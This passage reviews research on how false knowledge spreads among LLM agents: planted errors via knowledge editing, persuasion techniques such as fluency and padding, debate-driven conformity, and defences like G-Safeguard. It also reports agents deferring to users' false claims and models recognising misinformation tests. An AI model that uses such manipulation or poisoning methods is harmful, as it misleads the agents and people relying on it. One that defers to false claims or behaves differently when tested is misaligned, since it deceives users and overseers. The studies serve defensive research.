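G-Safeguard cut the attackers' success by more than half in most cases, but still left nearly a third of agents misled on common-sense questions. AgentSafe made the attacks more successful in mathematics. Without a defence, mathematics was the hardest subject for the attackers, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation for itself but can't work out a fact such as which sport Kenny Lofton played.

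A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), describes another approach to false information, in which agents with opposing views debate over several turns. Ju's results are a reason for caution, because more rounds of discussion increased acceptance of the false knowledge, though debate should work better if at least one side has the facts.

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, by Wang, He and colleagues, proposes a shared retrieval system to deal with stored falsehoods, meant to tolerate some corrupt participants. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025) cites Ju's study, as does *PropGuard* (2026), a defence that tracks how an attack spreads through a group.

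### Stronger models

Ju's experiment has no known replication on stronger models. The closest substitute is the set of undefended groups in *INFA-Guard*, and using a larger model did not protect them. Attackers had a 79.3% success rate on common-sense questions against groups running Qwen3-235B, which was higher than their rate against groups running GPT-4o-mini.

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how colluding agents can induce false beliefs about events. They built their test from real rumours and ran it on 14 families of models. The attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time against proprietary models and 70.6% against open ones. Models specialised in reasoning were more susceptible than base models. The false conclusions then deceived other models acting as judges over 60% of the time, a kind of onward spread that Ju's live chats could not isolate.

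The set-up in *Lying with Truths* is too different to confirm Ju's percentages. A stronger model would have learned most of the CounterFact answers in training, and might reject the claim about Lofton at once. But training can't supply this morning's events or the contents of a company's private files, so the model depends on other agents' reports for those. Ju's 2025 study of programming teams is less alarming, because those teams mostly withstood a planted error.

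### How far a simulated community generalises

Ju and colleagues say their chatroom mirrors a realistic deployment. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and other universities audited 576 such simulations of LLM societies, from 350 papers, for *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026). They checked six things, including whether the agents really interacted, whether the prompts steered them towards the result, and whether the models could guess the purpose of the experiment. They found at least one fault in 91.1% of the studies.

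They then re-ran five of the experiments with the faults removed. In one, on fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news at the end fell from 56% to 33%, and agents often asked for independent verification. In another, on friendships and enmities, the share of relationships that were "balanced", as a classic theory predicts, fell from 61% to 34%. Effects also weakened or changed in the experiments on herd behaviour and on passing a message down a chain, but the result on how social networks grow held up fairly well. The researchers chose these five experiments because each had a known fault and public code, so the re-runs can't show how many published results would fail.

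Ju's paper was not among the five. The principles also exclude studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves, and Ju's central claim is only about that. It doesn't matter to a platform's owner whether Vicuna agents spread rumours the way people do. The study would need a comparison with human data only if someone used it to draw conclusions about human communities.

The fake-news result is still relevant because one sentence in the prompt changed the outcome by more than 20 points. Ju and colleagues similarly found that a prompt to verify claims reduced the spread of false knowledge. The 42% acceptance rate therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions, and the rate could be much lower or higher on a platform with different instructions.

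Another difficulty with repeating the study on newer models is that they may recognise a misinformation test and be more careful in it than in actual use. In the audit, six leading models identified the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for earlier models in a smaller pilot.

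## Later experiments on disagreement and persuasion between agents

In the 2024 group chats, the agents only discussed the planted fact. Agents at work usually have a task to finish, and a false belief matters only if it spoils the result. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a false fact in a team of agents that writes programs, and it did almost no damage. They presented the study, *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, at an ICML 2025 workshop.

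### A planted error in a programming team

Each team had a project manager that interpreted the task, three coders that wrote the program together, and an executor that saved and ran it. All the agents in a team used the same model, either LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) or InternLM (7 billion). The teams worked through HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with tests, five times.

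For each exercise, Ju and colleagues had a language model write a false fact about something in the sample solution. In one exercise, the solution removes duplicates from a list with Python's set() function, and the false fact replaces set() with distinct(), which Python doesn't have. They then edited one coder to hold the false fact. Two of the editing methods they used, ROME and MEND, change the model's parameters. The third, IKE, only adds the false fact and some examples to the prompt.

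They recorded how often a team produced any program at all (the completion rate) and how well the programs passed the tests:

task success rate = sum of the test scores of all runs ÷ number of runs

| Team's model | No planted error | ROME | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 30.73% | 29.94% | 28.85% | 31.22% |
| Qwen | 71.46% | 70.98% | 71.34% | 71.71% |
| InternLM | 5.00% | 5.37% | 3.90% | 3.54% |

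No team's success rate changed by more than two points. Ju and colleagues describe a noticeable decline for InternLM and suggest that errors do more harm to teams that are bad at the task. But the InternLM teams failed almost every exercise with or without the errors, and did slightly better with the ROME edit than without it.

The error often could not have broken the program, because the team would not have used the disputed function or method anyway. Before any editing, the teams' programs avoided it in 62% of runs for Qwen, 65% for LLaMA and 78% for InternLM. A harder test would include only the exercises in which a team had used the disputed function before the edit.

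### Whether the team repaired the error

Ju and colleagues argue that the teams can recover by solving the problem another way. In their main example, a Qwen team had to compute a number sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous four. The planted error was that Python adds an item to a list with add() instead of append(). All five programs used append() before the edit, but only two did afterwards. The other three kept just the latest four numbers and updated them at each step, so they did not need to extend a list.

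These programs work, but "repair" overstates what happened, because nothing in the example suggests that another agent noticed or corrected the false belief. The edited coder may even have steered the team away from the simplest correct method, in which case the change is evidence of the error's influence as much as of the team's resistance to it.

The effect was also small across the whole dataset. Avoidance of the disputed fact rose by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points for Qwen teams and by 3.2 to 5.6 points for InternLM teams. The smallest increase, 12 runs out of 820, could easily be chance, but the largest, 46 runs, is harder to dismiss as chance.

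To test how many errors a team could tolerate, Ju and colleagues planted up to ten false facts per exercise in a coder on the LLaMA team. With ten, the completion rate fell to 62.35% under ROME but stayed at 97.44% under IKE. They conclude that a team can tolerate only a limited number of errors, but the IKE coder also received ten false facts and its team performed almost normally. A likelier explanation is that ten parameter changes damaged the ROME coder's general ability to work.

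Task success hardly changed in either case (28.41% and 29.14%). The ROME team's result is odd because the paper's formula gives a run without a program a score of zero, so nearly all the lost runs would have to be ones the team would have failed anyway. If the researchers instead scored only runs that produced a program, the true success rate was about 18%, and ten ROME edits did serious harm.

### Why the group chats went differently

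Ju and colleagues give two reasons why this team withstood an error when the 2024 chat groups didn't. First, a programmer can usually reach the same result in several ways, while a factual question has one answer. Second, the edited agent in the chats had been trained to push its claim, while the edited coder only held a false belief.

Ju's team tested the agents' answers in the chats, but only the finished program in the programming study. They did not question the other coding agents afterward, so a false fact could have spread among those agents without showing up in the results.

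Running a program also provides a check that conversation lacks, since a call to a function that doesn't exist fails immediately. This may be why extra rounds of interaction helped here but not in the chats. LLaMA teams with a planted error raised their success rate from 31.22% after one round to 45.06% after three, close to the 42.39% of teams without the error.

In *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the first of their explanations. This October revision of the programming study adds questions that require a single chain of facts, from CounterFact and a related dataset, MQuAKE-cf. Planted errors "substantially reduce success" on these questions but have little effect on programming. The teams often worked around an edited fact when programming but rarely when reasoning.

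In February, Ju and colleagues had reported "surprisingly little to no impact" from errors on critical points. The revised abstract, which gives no figures, limits that finding to tasks with more than one route to the answer. The medical team in Ju's 2024 threat scenario would often have no other route, because a diagnosis can depend on one fact about a disease.

### Whether disagreement helps

Ju and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that disagreement is what makes a team of agents useful. They argue that agents with identical knowledge can do no more together than one of them could alone. To test this, they replaced two of the three coders in each team with coders running on the other two models, assuming that different models hold partly conflicting knowledge.

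The LLaMA team's success rate rose from 30.73% to 46.83% when Qwen and InternLM were added. The improvement may come from Qwen being better at programming, since the team made up only of Qwen models scored 71.46%. InternLM was much worse than LLaMA. The mixed team scored higher than the 35.7% average of the three single-model teams, but much lower than the Qwen team.

The other two mixtures fit the same explanation. The InternLM team improved when it gained two stronger coders, and the Qwen team did slightly worse when it gained two weaker ones. To separate the effects of disagreement and skill, the researchers would need to mix models that program equally well. They nonetheless report in the revised abstract that this kind of disagreement "consistently" improves success.

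A team also needs some way to recognise its best idea. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to derive a threshold for the quality of the step that picks the final answer. A varied team does better than a uniform one above this threshold and worse below it. Good ideas are easier to recognise in programming because the team can run the code. In a discussion of facts, the agents may have only each other's arguments to judge by.

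*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) supports the idea that mixing model families makes agents somewhat more independent. Among debating teams of up to 30 agents, those drawn from three families gave less correlated answers than those drawn from one. The paper also estimates how many independent agents a team is equivalent to. Mixing raised this number from 1.12 to 1.34 on hard knowledge questions and from 1.79 to 2.25 on hard mathematics. Even the mixed teams were equivalent to only a small fraction of their actual size.

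### Agents that copy each other

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether debate helps agents correct each other's mistakes and reach better answers than they would alone. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question, read each other's reasoning, revised their answers twice and then voted. In one comparison, the agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with awkward numbers, and from difficult subjects in MMLU.

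| Questions and model | Single answer | Debate | Revision alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

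Debate scored below revision alone in all six cases, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as much text. Qwen agents did better on mathematics after reading about unrelated problems than after reading other agents' work on the same problem, which is evidence against the idea that they were learning from each other.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's paper, debate beat a single answer in four of the six cases, and Qwen agents changed wrong answers to right ones more readily than the reverse. The conference's summary of the paper, which says debate "amplifies rather than corrects" errors, is therefore too strong. But the results also show that the agents could have gained the benefits of debate without talking to each other. Only Ministral's performance collapsed, on mathematics, where an agent with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time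 after reading the others' responses.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the most common answer among their peers. This figure overstates the copying because it appears to include agents that already held that answer. Agreement among the Qwen agents in question was already 87.2% before they communicated.

Their small tests of mixed teams give Ju's claim little support. On mathematics, a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%, below both the all-Qwen and all-Llama teams. A team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0%, far above both the all-Llama and all-Ministral teams. On MMLU, both mixed teams scored below the average of their members. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) likewise reports that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

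Larger models may not solve the problem. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 58.6% on mathematics after debate and 63.0% after revision alone. A small reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, changed its answers far less often. Debate helped it on MMLU (90.0% against 87.0%) but not on mathematics. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran each of these follow-up tests on only 100 questions per subject.

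They suspect that models give in because companies train them to please users, but Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* found otherwise. It traced much of the effect to a group of layers in the middle of the network, where signs of a consensus could turn correct answers into wrong ones 44% to 98% of the time. Models from four families showed the same pattern before being trained to please users, and that training partly reduced it. Developers therefore can't expect to remove the weakness just by training models to flatter less.

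### What persuades a model

Ju's other 2025 work looks at single messages from one model to another. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model argue to another for a false answer from CounterFact, then asked the second model the question. They tested every pairing of LLaMA, Qwen, Falcon and GPT-4o on 1,919 facts. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade. Falcon was the most successful persuader, but without guidance even it struggled to convince the second model more than half the time.

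The researchers then told the persuader to use one of eleven techniques from psychology, such as flattery, appeals to authority, or wording that makes a claim easy to take in (the "fluency effect"). For this test, each model acted as both persuader and listener. The researchers also trained the three open models on pairs of messages, one that had worked and one that had failed, to teach the models to choose a technique themselves. The table gives success rates before and after this training.

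| Instruction to the persuader | LLaMA | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 28.97% → 30.22% | 44.35% → 40.75% | 68.06% → 69.62% |
| Fluency | 40.80% → 41.90% | 53.20% → 55.45% | 76.08% → 76.92% |
| Scarcity | 41.64% → 43.72% | 46.12% → 47.79% | 69.25% → 72.95% |
| Repetition | 25.95% → 34.29% | 55.29% → 54.09% | 73.06% → 74.10% |
| Authority | 32.93% → 33.51% | 42.05% → 34.76% | 61.49% → 56.75% |
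| Flattery | 20.84% → 33.51% | 34.13% → 32.57% | 65.50% → 67.48% |

Smooth wording made all four models more likely to accept falsehoods, while flattery had the opposite effect. With smooth wording, GPT-4o accepted 34.8% of falsehoods about people, compared with 23.5% without it. The effects of the other techniques varied by model, and Ju and colleagues conclude that no single technique works best in every case.

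The training was less successful than the paper suggests. The paper reports improvement under "nearly all" instructions, but Qwen got worse under eight of the twelve. The first row is the most relevant because the prompt there names no technique, so a model that had learned to choose well should do better. LLaMA and Falcon gained less than two points in that row, and Qwen lost more than three. One well-chosen line in the prompt would have helped an attacker more than the training did.

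Ju and colleagues also counted every fact, whether or not the listener could give the true answer beforehand. Falcon's 68% may therefore partly reflect a lack of knowledge. The 2024 experiment had the same weakness.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), including Ju, avoided this problem in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, which first appeared as *Disagreements in Reasoning*. For factual questions, they used only MMLU items that the listener had first answered correctly, so every success was a real change of answer. They tested seven models, several of which write out their reasoning before they answer, and examined what happens when the persuader sends that reasoning along with its message.

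Sending the reasoning raised the success rate by 21 points on average. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text.

| Text sent with the persuader's message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
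| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the advantage came from length. Padding worked almost as well as an argument, and repeating the conclusion worked better. Content also had some effect, since including another model's reasoning made the message less convincing than including none. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory arguments, but the other model may have argued for the right answer.

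This casts some doubt on how Ju and colleagues interpreted the effect of invented evidence in their 2024 study. They took it as proof that models respond to evidence, but adding evidence also makes a message longer and repeats its claim. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to compare the evidence with padding.

Reasoning also made listeners harder to mislead. In models that can switch reasoning on or off, switching it on lowered the rate at which they gave in by 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its message, and by 10.4 points when it sent its reasoning too. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step helped only slightly. Telling listeners to look for unsupported claims also helped, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt can make a model reject good arguments as well.

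They also tested whether a persuaded agent goes on to persuade another, which the 2024 chats couldn't isolate. In one factual chain, Qwen3-32B convinced a Hunyuan model 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% of the time when a small LLaMA model passed the argument on. In an opinion chain, the go-between made almost no difference (65.5% against 63.9%). The factual result suggests that falsehoods can become less persuasive as they pass from agent to agent, but the results varied with the models and the task.

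### When users and records disagree

An agent can also encounter false information in a customer's request or an outdated record. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 238 such tasks. In some, a simulated user states something false as fact. In others, a customer's name doesn't match the account, or two records contradict each other because one is out of date. To pass, the agent has to notice the conflict before doing anything harmful.

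No model reliably handled all three kinds of problem: conflicts between records, false claims by users and mismatched identities. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 79.7% of the conflicts but caught only 7.0% of the false claims. MiniMax-M3 caught the most false claims, 67.6%, but only 38.0% of the mismatched identities. In one task, the user asked for the import tariff on sushi and wrongly described it as Korean in origin. Most of the models calculated the tariff for Korea anyway.

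On questions about the birthplaces of historical figures, the best model caught 7 of 27 false claims. The agents often reasoned correctly only once the user sounded less certain, which suggests that they had known the answer but deferred to the user. GPT-5.1 recognized that a phone number was out of use, but used it after the user insisted. These failures give less reason to expect that better-informed models will reject falsehoods that Vicuna and Gemma accepted in 2024.

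Lyu and colleagues ran each task once, and several of their models are small or outdated. They also tested single agents, which may defer to a customer more than they would to another agent.
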